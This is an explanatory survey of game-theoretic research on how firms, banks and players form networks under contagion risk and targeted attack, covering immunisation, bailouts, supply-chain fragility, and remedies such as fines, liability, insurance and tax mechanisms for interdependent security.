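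The theorems describe extreme cases. In the example, *a*/*p* is 100, but the best payoff with random partners is only 37. That payoff would be more than 90% of *a*/*p* if *p* and *q* were both 0.0001 and *b* were 100,000. The proof about stable networks also requires more than 10²⁰⁰ players if *p* is 0.01, but its reasoning works in far smaller networks as long as two strangers' risks are nearly independent.

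Players in this model can reduce their risk only by having fewer links. If they can also buy protection, the networks they build can be highly robust to attack, according to *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack* (2025).

### Closed groups and random partners

Players can have slightly more links, and slightly higher payoffs, if they form closed groups, which are cliques with no links to anyone outside.

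Suppose players link to random partners, *p* and *q* are equal and very small, and each player has 5% more links than the critical number. The links that would transmit a failure then join about 9% of the players into one large cluster that spans the network. This cluster almost certainly contains somebody who fails on their own, so nearly everyone in it fails.

A closed group has only about 1/*p* members, and on average about one of them fails on its own. That failure can reach a given player through a large cascade only if both the player and the member who failed first belong to the group's large cluster. The chance of this is about 9% of 9%, or less than 1%. Blume and colleagues prove that closed groups can therefore earn slightly more than *a*/*p* per player, which is not possible for players with random partners.

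Closed groups do not solve the problem of too many links. If two groups were the best size, their members would be safe enough to want links with each other. The groups that last are larger, and their members are so likely to fail that outsiders do not want to link to them. One group of the best size can survive among these larger groups because its members refuse links to such risky outsiders. Some players in a stable network can therefore do well even though the worst-off do badly.

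### When groups can break away

*Network Formation and Systemic Risk* (Erol and Vohra, 2014) also predicts closed groups, but of the best size. In its model, each link between two firms turns out good with probability α and bad otherwise. Each firm then chooses to default on all its partners or none. In the main version, a bad link does so much more damage than a good link is worth that a firm defaults if it has even one bad link or defaulting partner. One bad link therefore brings down every firm connected to it, directly or indirectly.

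A firm with *d* links, in a component with *e* links, expects *d*α*ᵉ* times the value of a good link. Firms form closed groups because two unlinked firms in the same component can always do better by linking to each other and each dropping another partner. Each still has the same number of partners, but the component has one fewer link that could go bad.

With 55 firms, the formulas give these results:

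| | α = 0.95 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in each group | 5 | 11 |
| Expected payoff per firm, in good links | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Chance that a given group fails | 40% | 42% |
| Chance that all 55 firms fail | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 72 |

When links become safer, firms form fewer and larger groups, which makes a total collapse far more likely. The firms are still better off, and Erol and Vohra prove that no other network would give them a higher total payoff.

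This result depends on letting any set of firms break away together. If only pairs can change their links, groups of 25 are also stable when α is 0.99. Each firm in such a group has an expected payoff of only 1.2, but leaving for a single new partner would give it 0.99. Blume and colleagues also consider only changes by one or two players. In their model, some members of an oversized group would gain by leaving together to form a smaller one.

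The strength of contagion also affects how many links firms form. When one bad link ruins every firm in a component, a firm that adds a risky link suffers all the consequences itself, so it has reason to be careful. Erol and Vohra also consider weak contagion, where a firm without bad links defaults only if all its partners do. Firms in large stable networks then have almost twice the efficient number of links, because each link makes a firm more likely to default on its other partners.

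Both versions assume that links go bad independently. If all links go bad together or not at all, keeping groups separate protects nobody, and every firm links to every other.

### When lenders can charge for risk

Players in these models cannot charge each other for risk, but banks can. In *Systemic Risk in Endogenous Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2014) let each lender set an interest rate that depends on whom the borrower lends to. Suppose bank 3 lends to bank 2, which could lend to a risky bank 1. If the loan to bank 1 would endanger bank 3 too much, bank 3 can offer bank 2 a lower rate for not making it. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, with these three banks, bank 2 lends to bank 1 only if the loan is efficient.

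Interest rates do not solve the problem in a longer chain. If bank 3 also borrows from bank 4, a failure at bank 1 could spread to bank 4 and beyond, but the rate bank 3 charges bank 2 covers only the risk to bank 3. Acemoglu and colleagues study a ring in which every bank borrows from the next one. For some range of returns, all the banks lend in equilibrium, although the total payoff would be higher if one of them broke the ring by keeping its money as cash. More detailed contracts might prevent this, but the model assumes banks cannot write contracts that depend on the whole network.

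Banks may also have too few links. Suppose every bank can absorb a loss of 30, and one bank loses 80. It absorbs 30 and falls 50 short on its debts. If it has one lender, that lender absorbs 30, falls 20 short and defaults too. If it has two lenders, each loses 25 and survives. Acemoglu and colleagues find an equilibrium in which every bank lends to only one borrower, although everyone together would do better if each bank split its lending equally between two. A bank that made this change alone would expose itself and its own lender to failures in a second ring of banks, while much of the benefit would go to banks further along.

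Blume and colleagues and Acemoglu and colleagues reach opposite conclusions about links because they make different assumptions about what a second link does. In the Blume model, a second link adds a new risk without changing the risk from the first, while in the Acemoglu model, a second loan replaces half of the first, so it also reduces the loss from any one borrower.

### When links bring supplies

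An extra link can also be a backup. After a fire stopped production at a Philips semiconductor plant in March 2000, Ericsson could not get essential parts and had to stop production too. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, model firms that need several inputs and have several possible suppliers for each. The firms choose how much to spend on making these relationships reliable, but not who their suppliers are.

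If each relationship works with probability *x* and each supplier can produce with probability *r*, a firm that needs *m* inputs and has *n* possible suppliers for each can produce with probability

[1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ]ᵐ

Firms in a long supply chain are in the same position as their suppliers, so this probability must equal *r*. With two inputs and two suppliers for each, the highest solution is about 86% if *x* is 0.85, but the only solution is zero if *x* is 0.84. Production drops from 79% to zero when *x* falls below 27/32, or about 0.844.

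This change is more abrupt than the one Blume and colleagues describe, where failures increase quickly but continuously beyond the critical number of links. Supply chains also change gradually if each firm needs only one specially sourced input. With two suppliers for that input, about 8% of firms can produce when *x* is 0.51, and the share falls smoothly to zero at 0.50. If firms need several inputs, production collapses because losing any one input stops a firm, which then stops its own customers.

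A planner would never leave the network at the edge of such a collapse, because spending a little more there would bring an enormous benefit. Elliott and colleagues prove that firms can end up there for a range of costs if each needs at least three inputs, and their calculations suggest the same for two. A firm that strengthens its supply relationships also helps its customers, but it ignores that benefit when deciding how much to spend. These firms therefore invest too little in their links, whereas the players in Blume and colleagues' model form too many.

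In long supply chains, it is always an equilibrium for no firm to invest. Elliott and colleagues assume that firms instead reach the best equilibrium available, and even that one can be at the edge of collapse, so the result does not depend on firms failing to coordinate.

### Expecting a rescue

A government that rescues failing firms can change which links firms form. *Network formation and its Impact on Systemic Risk* (Erol, 2016) compares networks with and without expected bailouts. Without bailouts, firms form small, sparsely connected clusters to avoid losses caused by their partners' partners. Bailouts remove this danger, so firms connect around a few central ones. A healthy central firm helps many others survive, but when a central firm fails, many others fail too. Bailouts therefore increase the risk of widespread failure, even if no firm chooses riskier investments or more partners,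 but they still raise expected welfare.

Erol (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about welfare in *Network Hazard*. The simplest version of the model has one hub bank and many small banks that decide whether to connect to it. Suppose connecting is worth 1 to a small bank but exposes it to half of the hub's losses. The hub and the small banks each expect to lose 1 from their own shocks, and each connected bank passes 0.1% of its total losses back to the hub. Small banks connect until the hub's expected loss reaches 2, because half of that loss equals the value of connecting. This happens when 500 have connected.

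Now suppose everyone expects the government to halve the share of losses that passes to the hub. The number of connected banks doubles to 1,000, so the hub's expected loss is 2 again. The small banks gain nothing on average, and the government still has to pay for the intervention. The system also depends more on the hub. If the hub's own shock is 1 larger than expected, the small banks lose about 667 in total instead of 333.

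The government would do better if it could promise not to intervene, but Erol assumes that it cannot. Once the links exist, intervening is worthwhile if it is cheap enough, and the banks know this. The loss of welfare also depends on the small banks being nearly identical. If some valued the connection much more than others, they would keep part of the benefit. The two models probably differ on welfare because small banks in the later one keep connecting until the benefit is gone, while firms in the earlier one can form and change links as a group.

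There is some historical evidence that expected support makes networks more concentrated. Erol cites work with Anderson and Ordoñez on the Federal Reserve System, which began offering emergency loans to US banks in 1914. Banks' deposits with one another then became more concentrated around the regional Federal Reserve Banks. The timing fits the theory, but there is usually no record of whether banks expected a rescue, and they may have had other reasons to keep deposits near a new source of cash.

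## What happens when players choose both links and protection?

Players who can buy both links and protection may build a network around a protected hub without a designer. In *Strategic Network Formation with Attack and Immunization*, Goyal, Jabbari and colleagues (2016) study a game in which every player makes both choices at once. They add an attacker to the version of Bala and Goyal's model in which benefits do not fade with distance.

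Each of *n* players decides which links to buy, at a price of λ each, and whether to immunise, at a price of *c*. Both ends of a link share its benefits and risks, whoever paid for it. The attacker sees the result and strikes one vulnerable region, killing everyone in it. A player's payoff is

(expected number of players it can reach after the attack) − λ × (links it bought) − (*c* if it immunised)

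Players count themselves among those they can reach, and a player who dies reaches nobody. Goyal and colleagues consider three attackers:

- The *maximum carnage* attacker strikes the largest vulnerable region, and picks at random if several are equally large.
- The *random* attacker picks any vulnerable player with equal probability, so it strikes larger regions more often.
- The *maximum disruption* attacker strikes the region whose loss leaves the lowest welfare. Since the players have already spent their money, this means leaving the smallest sum of squared component sizes.

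Suppose two immunised players are each linked to a pair of vulnerable players and connected to each other only through one more vulnerable player. The maximum carnage attacker strikes one of the pairs. The random attacker strikes the connecting player with probability 1/5. The maximum disruption attacker always strikes the connecting player, because this leaves two groups of three, worth 18, while killing a pair would leave one group of five, worth 25.

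### A star without a designer

In a game with ten players and a maximum carnage attacker, a link and immunisation each cost 2. Nine players each buy a link to the tenth, who immunises. The attacker kills one of the nine outer players at random. Each outer player therefore survives with probability 8/9 and, if it survives, reaches nine players including itself, so its expected payoff is 9 × 8/9 − 2 = 6. The immunised player always survives and gets 9 − 2 = 7.

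Nobody can gain by changing their choices alone. These are the main alternatives:

| Change | Payoff now | Payoff after |
|---|---|---|
| The hub gives up its immunisation | 7 | 0 |
| An outer player also immunises | 6 | 5 |
| An outer player drops its link | 6 | 0.9 |
| An outer player drops its link and immunises | 6 | −1 |
| An outer player adds a link to another outer player | 6 | −4 |

Without immunisation at the hub, all ten players would form one region and die together. The last change in the table also fails, because two linked outer players would form the largest region and the attacker would be certain to strike them.

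Total welfare is 61, compared with 82 for a tree of ten players without an attacker, because lost connections reduce welfare by 19 and immunisation reduces it by 2. The hub does better than the others because it does not pay for any links, unlike the centre of Jackson and Wolinsky's star. If immunisation cost more than 1 + λ, which is 3 here, each player would rather be an outer player than the hub. But once the others have linked to it, the hub is willing to pay up to 9 for immunisation.

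As in the design game, everyone on the star immunising is also an equilibrium. At a price of 2, this equilibrium is slightly better for the group, with a total of 62, but at a price of 4 it is much worse, with 42 compared with 59. At a price of 2, an outer player will immunise if no more than three other outer players are still vulnerable.

### A limit on spare links

When there is an attacker, a player can gain by buying a link that closes a cycle, which nobody does in Bala and Goyal's model. Let a link cost 2 and immunisation 3, and arrange ten players in a ring, alternately immunised and vulnerable. Each buys the link to the next player clockwise. An attack kills one vulnerable player and leaves the other nine connected, so an immunised player gets 9 − 2 − 3 = 4. If an immunised player dropped its link, the ring would become a line that an attack could cut. That player would then reach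 five players on average, counting itself, and its payoff would fall to 5 − 3 = 2.

The ring is an equilibrium, but its total welfare is 46, compared with 60 for a star with an immunised hub at the same prices. The ring's four extra immunisations account for 12 of the difference, and its one extra link accounts for the other 2.

Goyal and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with *n* ≥ 4 players has at most 2*n* − 4 links, less than twice the number in a tree. The players in a vulnerable region either all survive an attack or are all destroyed, so they never need a second route to one another, and the links inside each region form a tree. The researchers then shrink every such region to a single node, so that an attack removes at most one node.

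Suppose this smaller network contains a cycle with a *chord*, a link that directly joins two nodes on opposite sides of the cycle. If both ends of the chord survive an attack, at least one of the two routes between them around the cycle also survives. If either end dies, the chord connects nobody. Whoever bought the chord could therefore drop it and save λ without losing any connections, so an equilibrium has no chords.

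We can bound the number of links by repeatedly removing a node that has at most two, until four nodes remain. Such a node always exists, because a 1978 theorem by Wolfgang Mader implies that any network without a chord has a node with at most two links. Four nodes without a chord have at most four links between them, and each of the *n* − 4 removals took away at most two, so the total is at most 2(*n* − 4) + 4 = 2*n* − 4.

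Some equilibria reach this limit. For example, if a link costs no more than 1/2 and immunisation is expensive enough, two vulnerable players may each buy links to all the others, who are immunised. With ten players, these two buy 16 links in total.

### Why players join, and why they may not

An equilibrium is *non-trivial* if it has at least one link and at least one immunised player. Goyal and colleagues prove that under maximum carnage or random attack, every non-trivial equilibrium is connected if a link costs more than 1. A link to an immunised player does not enlarge any vulnerable region, so it does not make an attack on the buyer more likely. If someone in a component finds such a link worth its price, an outsider should too, because the outsider would gain access to the whole component, while the existing buyer would have at least itself without the link. The argument is longer for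 outsiders who are themselves possible targets. In the earlier example, if nine of the ten players formed a star and the tenth stood alone, the tenth would get about 0.9 and could raise this to 6 by linking to the hub.

But if nobody has immunised, players may have no reason to form links. At the same prices, ten players with no links and no immunisation are also in equilibrium. A link to an isolated player would cost 2, reach only one more person, and make the pair the attacker's only target. Each player gets 0.9, for a total of 9. With 1,000 players the total is 999, compared with 996,001 for a star with an immunised hub. The price of anarchy therefore grows in proportion to the number of players. In Cerdeiro and colleagues' game the designer chooses the links, so players cannot end up without any.

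Simulations by Goyal and colleagues suggest that this failure is a real possibility. They started with 50 players who had about five random links each and who took turns improving their position by changing one link, their immunisation or both. When links and immunisation were each priced at 2, the players ended up with roughly a tree and high welfare. At 6, some runs recovered after a few players immunised and others linked to them, while other runs ended with no links. At 10, every run ended with no links and a total welfare of 49, although a star with an immunised hub is also an equilibrium at that price, with a total welfare of 1,901.

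When networks did form, the players who immunised were usually those whose protection was most useful. In 200 runs with 100 players and cheaper links, the player with the most links always immunised, although only 23% of players did so on average. Players who immunised early seem to have attracted links because they were safe to connect to.

### How much can an attack destroy?

Goyal and colleagues also prove that, if prices stay fixed as the network grows, welfare in a non-trivial equilibrium is at least *n*² − O(*n*^(5/3)) under maximum carnage or random attack, where O(*x*) is an amount that grows no faster than a fixed multiple of *x*. In November 2025, *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack*, by Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich, improved this bound to *n*² − O(*n*), the same form as for a tree without an attacker. The new bound means that the average player's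 loss stays below a fixed limit however large the network becomes, whereas under the earlier one it could grow with *n*^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million players.

The proof concerns vulnerable players who are the only connection between two parts of the network. Suppose the route between two immunised players passes through *p* of them. The attacker strikes each with probability at least 1/*n*, and each of these attacks would disconnect the two immunised players from each other. Their gains from a direct link would total at least *p* − 1, so one of them would gain at least (*p* − 1)/2 and would buy the link if this exceeded its cost, λ. In equilibrium, *p* is therefore at most 2λ + 1, which is 5 when a link costs 2.

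Each of these players is also an unlikely target. In a non-trivial equilibrium, every vulnerable region that the attacker might strike is a single player, and these players are all equally likely to die. Some player in the middle of the network reaches at least half of the others whenever it survives, and it would gain from immunising if there were only a few possible targets. Doubez and colleagues use this to show that the chance of an attack on any one player is at most 2*c*/*n*, so an immunised player expects to lose at most 2 + 4*c*(λ + 1) players from its component. When both prices are 2, this bound is 26, regardless of the network's size.

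### The attacker who aims at welfare

For maximum disruption, Goyal and colleagues proved their bound only for connected equilibria, because even a link to an immunised player can change which region the attacker prefers. Doubez and colleagues give an example in which an immunised player expects an attack that would leave it in a group of two. If it links to a region of seven vulnerable players, the attacker strikes that region instead, and the player ends up in a group of 11. The player would therefore pay almost 9 for the link, even though all seven players in that region are certain to die.

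Even so, Doubez and colleagues prove that welfare is again *n*² − O(*n*) in every non-trivial equilibrium if both prices are above 1. This attacker always prefers a target whose loss breaks up the network to one of equal size whose loss does not, so players have a strong reason to avoid such weak points.

An example from Goyal and colleagues shows the difference. Two rings of six players, alternately immunised and vulnerable, are connected only through a thirteenth player, who is vulnerable and bought both links. Under maximum carnage this can be an equilibrium, because the attacker strikes the connecting player with probability only 1/7. Under maximum disruption the attacker would always destroy the connecting player, who therefore would not buy the links.

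Doubez and colleagues show that the attacker no longer targets such weak points once the network has more than (λ + *c* + 2)(3λ + 2*c*) players, which is 60 when both prices are 2. Beyond that size, every non-trivial equilibrium is connected, and an attack kills at most one player and leaves the others connected.

### What the bounds can hide

Doubez and colleagues point out that the *n*² in these bounds comes from how the game measures welfare. Each player gets 1 for everyone it can reach, so a connected network is worth about *n*² before costs, and a loss of order *n*^(5/3) is small by comparison. If each player instead lost 1 for everyone it could not reach, the *n*² would disappear. The best network would then have a total cost of order *n*, while the 2016 bound would allow a cost of order *n*^(5/3), which is far more in a large network. The new bound would still guarantee a cost within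 a fixed multiple of the lowest possible.

That multiple can be large. In a star of 1,000 players where each link costs 2 and immunisation costs 10, welfare is 995,993 if only the hub immunises. If everyone immunises, which is also an equilibrium, welfare is 988,002, less than 1% lower. Total costs, however, are 4,007 when only the hub immunises and 11,998 when everyone does, about three times as much.

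The good results also depend on the attacker. Doubez and colleagues construct an attacker that assigns a score to each component size and strikes where the remaining components will have the lowest total score. In their example, a link and immunisation each cost 6. Nine players form a star with an immunised hub and four arms of two vulnerable players each, and everyone else is isolated. The attacker normally kills one of the isolated players, but they choose the scores so that it would be certain to kill any isolated player who linked to the star. Immunising as well would bring that player's spending to 12, which is more than belonging to a group of ten is worth.

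The isolated players therefore stay isolated, and total welfare is only *n* + 17. The attack kills just one isolated player, so nearly all the loss comes from links that players are afraid to build. This is how this attacker can leave welfare lower than an attacker who tries to minimise it, though it does not always do so. In a large network, a tree in which everyone immunises is an equilibrium against this attacker too, because anyone who gave up their immunisation would be the only possible target.

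### Can players find their best choice?

A player in a network of 50 has 2⁴⁹ possible sets of links to choose from, and can combine any of them with immunisation. If finding the best combination were impractical, it would be hard to believe real players reach an equilibrium. The problem is NP-hard in many related games, where players want to be close to the centre of the network. *Efficient Best Response Computation for Strategic Network Formation under Attack* (Friedrich, Ihde and colleagues, 2016) shows that in this game the number of steps needed grows at most with *n*⁵ under maximum carnage and *n*⁶ under random attack, where *n* is the number of players.

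Their method relies on the fact that a player never needs two links to the same connected group of immunised players, or to the same vulnerable region. It merges each such group or region, then merges parts of the network that no single attack can separate, until a tree remains. It then works through the tree branch by branch, checking whether a further link would save enough connections to justify its price. The method treats groups with no immunised players differently. A vulnerable player wants to join as many of their members as it can with few links, but must also consider the size of the region this creates.

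In simulations with both prices at 2, players who always made their best choice reached an equilibrium in about half as many rounds as players who could make only small changes, and welfare was close to the maximum. In one run with 50 players, a well-connected player immunised in the first round, everyone who moved afterwards linked to it, and the network settled after four rounds. Play does not always settle, however, since Goyal and colleagues found a case in which players' best choices lead them back to where they started.

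For the third attacker, *Computing a Best Response against a Maximum Disruption Attack* (Àlvarez and Messegué, 2023) gives a method whose running time is also bounded by a power of *n*. The method works only if the network would be connected without the links the player buys. Doubez and colleagues describe the problem as solved without mentioning this condition, which excludes important cases such as a player deciding whether to connect two separate groups.

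### Contagion without immunisation

If immunisation is too expensive for anyone and an attack always spreads, a connected network cannot be an equilibrium, because any attack would kill everyone and so nobody would pay for a link. Chen, Jabbari and colleagues (2019), in *Network Formation under Random Attack and Probabilistic Spread*, remove immunisation from the game but let the attack cross each link only with probability *p*. Connected networks can then be equilibria.

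Players may build more links in this version, but at most on the order of (*n* log *n*)/*p*. If one part of the network had many more links than that, an attack that reached any player in it would almost certainly kill them all. A link that closes a cycle inside that part would then be useless, because its buyer would either be dead or still have another route. Chen and colleagues know of no equilibrium with more than a fixed multiple of *n* links, so the true limit may be lower.

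They also prove that in a large enough network, any equilibrium with at least one link has a component containing at least a third of the players. If the number of links is at most a fixed multiple of *n*, welfare is at least a fixed share of *n*², though that share can be well below 1. On a large star, for example, the attack almost always starts at an outer player and reaches the hub with probability *p*. If it does, the hub dies and the survivors are cut off from one another. Welfare is therefore about (1 − *p*)*n*², or 40% of the maximum when *p* is 0.6. With an immunised hub, it would be close to 100%.

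When attacks are very contagious, a planner would do better to build two separate stars of equal size, since at least one would always survive. Welfare is then about (2 − *p*)*n*²/4, which is higher than for a single star when *p* is above 2/3. The network with no links is still an equilibrium if a link costs 1 or more, so the price of anarchy again grows in proportion to *n*.

### Why don't players build too many links?

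In Blume and colleagues' model, where no partner is safe, players keep adding links until contagion has destroyed most of the network's value. This does not happen in Goyal and colleagues' game, partly because immunised players are safe partners.

How players benefit from links also matters. Blume's players earn the same amount from every link, so someone with 90 links may still want another. In the game with immunisation, a link is valuable only for the people it lets a player reach. An outer player on a star already reaches every survivor through one link, so a second would add nothing even if it were free. This difference seems to have a large effect of its own, because Chen and colleagues' results show that a sparse network keeps a fixed share of its maximum value even when nobody can immunise.

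Goyal's attacker strikes once regardless of the network's size, while the number of initial failures in Blume's model grows with the network. Chen and colleagues add that both players must agree to a link in Blume's model, and they consider the two models hard to compare directly.

Consent probably doesn't explain the difference. Goyal and colleagues examined a version in which a player can refuse any link at no cost. Nobody refuses a link in equilibrium, and their results on the number of links, connectedness and welfare still hold. Blume and colleagues' decision to judge a network by its worst-off player doesn't explain the difference either. On a star of 1,000 players with an immunised hub and both prices at 2, even the worst-off players have an expected payoff of 996 each.

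Two assumptions probably matter more. Connection has to remain valuable as the network grows, as in the design game, and immunisation has to work every time. If a hub's protection failed in 10% of attacks, everyone on the star would die in those cases, and expected losses would rise from order *n* to order *n*². Goyal and colleagues leave imperfect immunisation to later work.

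## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Kunreuther and Heal discuss six ways to make airlines take account of the danger that their bags pose to others: fines, subsidies, regulation backed by inspections, liability, insurance and industry associations. All six leave the network as it is, and most apply to every airline, not just the few that could tip the rest.

### Fines, subsidies and rules

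In the earlier example with ten airlines, screening is worth about 180.9 to an airline if none of the others screens and 200 if they all do. If it costs 190, a fine of just over 9.1 for each unscreened trip makes every airline screen, whatever it expects the others to do. Nobody then pays the fine, and like the subsidy in the tipping example, it need not last. (The mistaken threshold of 80.9 in the draft by Kunreuther and Heal would raise the fine to 109.1.)

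If screening costs 240, the airlines face a prisoner's dilemma, and only a fine above 59.1 is sure to make them screen. The regulator can never let the fine fall below 40, because an airline would then save money by dropping screening.

To find the smallest fine that works, the regulator has to know what screening costs. It could instead charge each unscreened airline for the harm it does to the others, which is 100 per trip if the others all screen. It would then need to know the transfer risk and the value of a plane, but not the airlines' screening costs. With a fine of 100, all ten airlines would screen at any cost up to about 281. That is only slightly above 276.5, the highest cost at which universal screening is worthwhile.

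A subsidy affects the airlines' choices the same way as a fine, but the regulator has to pay it when it works. At a screening cost of 190, subsidizing all ten airlines would cost about 91 for every ten trips.

Kunreuther and Heal recommend compulsory screening when it costs between 180.9 and 200. In that range, each airline prefers to screen once it knows that the others must. At costs from 200 to 276.5, a rule would still leave every airline better off, but each would gain by breaking it, so inspections would matter much more. They suggest that private inspectors and insurers could check compliance, while firms choose how to meet the standard. They also see a case for building codes, because a collapsed building disrupts the local economy in ways that its owner does not pay for.

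A rule is less flexible than a fine when costs differ. Suppose there are two airlines, and screening costs one 185 and the other 350. If both have to screen, the total is 535. With a fine of 100, the first would screen and the second would pay the fine. The total would be 485, not counting the fine, which is a transfer.

### Liability and insurance

Under a liability rule, an airline pays when its bag destroys another airline's plane. Suppose there are two airlines and the second screens its bags. Failing to screen would cost the first airline 300, made up of 200 for its own planes and 100 in damages. Kunreuther and Heal therefore conclude that the first airline would screen at any cost below 300. If the second airline did not screen, the limit would be 280, because some of the bombs the first airline passed on would reach planes that the second airline's own bags had already destroyed. Both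 airlines would therefore screen whenever the cost was below 280, which is the best outcome.

A court has to establish whose bag caused the loss, which took months of forensic work after Lockerbie, but it does not need to know the probabilities or the cost of screening. Courts may also reject such claims. Kunreuther and Heal cite *H. R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.*, a New York case, for the rule that someone who negligently sets fire to a building owes damages to its owner but not to the owners of other buildings it spreads to.

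One alternative is a standard of due care, under which a player pays a penalty after an incident only if it had invested less than the standard requires. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) attributes this standard to Varian. To apply it, the court has to know how much protection is adequate and how much the player had.

An insurer can reward an airline for screening by lowering its premium, but if each airline has a separate insurer, the discount will be too small. Suppose that screening costs 185 and that neither of two airlines screens. If the first airline starts to screen, its insurer saves 180 and can't afford a discount that covers the cost. The second airline's insurer also saves 80, but the first insurer has no reason to include that saving in its discount.

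An insurer that covered both airlines would save 280 on each if both screened. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that it could require both to screen and cut each premium by 200, which is more than the 185 each airline would spend on screening. The insurer could afford discounts of up to 280, so the arrangement could also work if screening cost each airline 240. The insurer might be a public programme or a monopoly, but a monopoly could keep most of the savings unless its prices were restrained.

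All of this requires the insurer to know who screens. Otherwise it faces *moral hazard*, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else bears the loss. If the premium is the same with or without screening, an airline that bears a share *d* of its own losses will screen only if screening costs less than 200*d*, even when the other airline screens. At a cost of 185, insurance that covered more than 7.5% of the loss would destroy the equilibrium in which both screen. Deductibles help by leaving part of the loss with the airline, but here that part would have to be so large that the insurance would hardly be worth having, so inspections are a better remedy.

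Cyber-insurance has the same problem, and Naghizadeh and Liu identify another, *adverse selection*, in which the users at highest risk are the most eager to buy insurance. An insurer can respond by inspecting its clients' devices and writing the required protection into the contract. But an insurer that covered a whole computer network to correct the externality would also need large reserves, because one virus could damage all its clients at once.

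### Why players may refuse to join

A single insurer also has to keep its clients from leaving. Suppose all ten airlines join a scheme that requires screening, which costs 240 per airline. If one airline left and stopped screening, the other nine would still do best as a group by continuing to screen, so the one that left would expect to lose only 200. To keep every airline in, the scheme could charge each one at most 200, which would leave it 400 short of the total cost of screening.

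With two or three airlines, none would choose to leave the scheme. If one did, the others would no longer find screening worthwhile, and the airline that left would expect to lose about 280.

An industry association can make leaving more expensive by having its members refuse bags from airlines that do not screen. In this example, that would keep all ten airlines in the scheme if leaving cost an airline more than 40 per trip in lost connecting business. As a precedent, Kunreuther and Heal report that members of the International Air Transport Association do not honour a non-member's ticket unless it meets the association's conditions. They also think passengers would prefer airlines with the association's approval. But if airlines believe they can't afford screening even when everyone does it, they will resist such a rule and ask the government to pay, as they have done.

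### Two mechanisms and an impossibility result

More elaborate taxes can lead players to the social optimum even if the regulator does not know their costs. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, set three goals for such a scheme:

- *Social optimality*: players choose the investments that minimise their total cost.
- *Weak budget balance*: taxes at least cover rewards, so the scheme needs no outside money.
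- *Voluntary participation*: no player would be better off leaving alone. If one does leave, the others choose what is best for them as a group, and the one that left responds to that.

In the *Externality mechanism*, each player proposes an investment and a price for every player. The plan is the average of the proposed investments. Each player pays a penalty if its proposal differs from that of the next player in a fixed order, and the prices it faces depend only on what others propose. In equilibrium, everyone proposes the optimal plan and nobody pays a penalty. Each player then pays towards the others' investments in proportion to how much it would benefit from a small increase in them. The taxes and rewards always add up to zero, but players may prefer to leave the scheme. With 122 airlines, each would have to submit 244 numbers, and Naghizadeh and Liu leave open how the players would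 find the equilibrium.

In the *Pivotal mechanism*, a player's tax is the others' total cost at the optimum minus what their total cost would be if the player left. A negative tax is a reward. No player gains by leaving, because its own cost plus its tax equals the group's lowest possible total cost minus the others' total cost without it, and this difference can't exceed the player's cost outside the mechanism. But the rewards may add up to more than the taxes.

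A star network with five players shows how each mechanism can fail. Each player expects to lose 100e^(−*z*), where *z* is its own effort plus its neighbours' effort, and a unit of effort costs 10. At the optimum, only the centre makes any effort.

| | Centre's total cost | Each outer player's total cost | Scheme's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme, only the centre invests | 33.0 | 10.0 | – |
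| Optimum without taxes | 41.1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Externality mechanism | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Pivotal mechanism | 9.1 | 2.2 | −31.1 |
| The player leaves alone | 33.0 | 2.5 | – |

The Externality mechanism makes everyone better off than having no mechanism, but an outer player can cut its cost from 9.8 to 2.5 by leaving while the others stay in. The Pivotal mechanism keeps everyone in but needs 31.1 in outside funding.

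No other tax could get every player here to accept the optimal plan without outside money. The centre needs at least 8.1 to accept it, while each outer player will pay at most 0.5, so any scheme falls at least 6.1 short. In a star with *n* players, a scheme's surplus is at most 10(1 − ln *n*), which is negative whenever *n* is three or more.

Naghizadeh and Liu conclude that no single tax scheme can meet all three goals in every security game. A scheme could still meet all three in a particular game. Their other counterexample uses a smooth approximation of the weakest-link case, in which the goals conflict only if there are enough players. As the approximation gets closer to a true weakest link, the number of players required grows without limit, so we can infer little from the example about the exact weakest-link case.

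The three goals are compatible in some games where players depend more on others' efforts than on their own. One such game modifies the five-player example to have three players, all linked, with each player's effort protecting itself half as much as it protects each of the others. Under the Externality mechanism, each player's cost is 16.9. If one leaves, there are three possible equilibria. In the first, only the player that left invests, and its cost rises to 52.2. In the second, all three invest, but the player that left invests the most and its cost rises to 44.0. In the third, only the other two invest, and the cost to the player that left falls to 2.7. Whether a player stays therefore depends on which equilibrium it expects after leaving. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest that players who meet repeatedly could punish a departure by choosing an equilibrium that is bad for whoever left.

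The result depends on security being *non-excludable*, meaning that players benefit even if they don't contribute. An association that refuses unscreened bags weakens this condition by denying outsiders something valuable.

### Moving first

As in the tipping example, an airline can gain by screening first if the others see this and follow. When protection choices are substitutes, however, moving first can make free-riding worse. In the safeguards game that Hargreaves Heap and Seven analyse, two players who choose at the same time each build a safeguard that works with probability 1/3. If the first player instead commits to a probability *x* and the second sees it, the second chooses (1 − *x*)/2 and the first player's payoff is (1 − *x*²)/4. This payoff is highest when *x* = 0, so the first player does best to build nothing.

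| | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff | Chance that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 0.222 | 0.222 | 56% |
| One commits first | 0.250 | 0.125 | 50% |

The first player gains only if it cannot add protection later. Once the second player has chosen 1/2, the first would want to raise its own protection to 1/4. If the second player expected this, it would choose less than 1/2. So if a rule made large firms publish binding security plans before small ones, it could help airlines coordinate but reduce protection where firms can rely on one another's safeguards.

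### Agreements to share the cost

Firms can also pay for one another's protection directly. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan (2022), in *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks*, start from the European horse-meat scandal of 2013, in which a supplier's deliberate contamination hurt retailers' sales and reputation. In their model, a firm is safe only if it removes the risk from its own operations and inspects what it receives from each unsafe partner. Firms that cooperate can make a supplier safe once instead of each inspecting its products.

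In one example, a supplier sells to two retailers. Each retailer can spend 10 to secure its own operations and 16 to inspect the supplier's products, and has far more than that to lose. Making the supplier safe costs 20, but the supplier itself would lose only 5 from contamination. If the firms act alone, the retailers inspect and the total cost is 57, compared with 40 if the firms cooperate to make the supplier safe.

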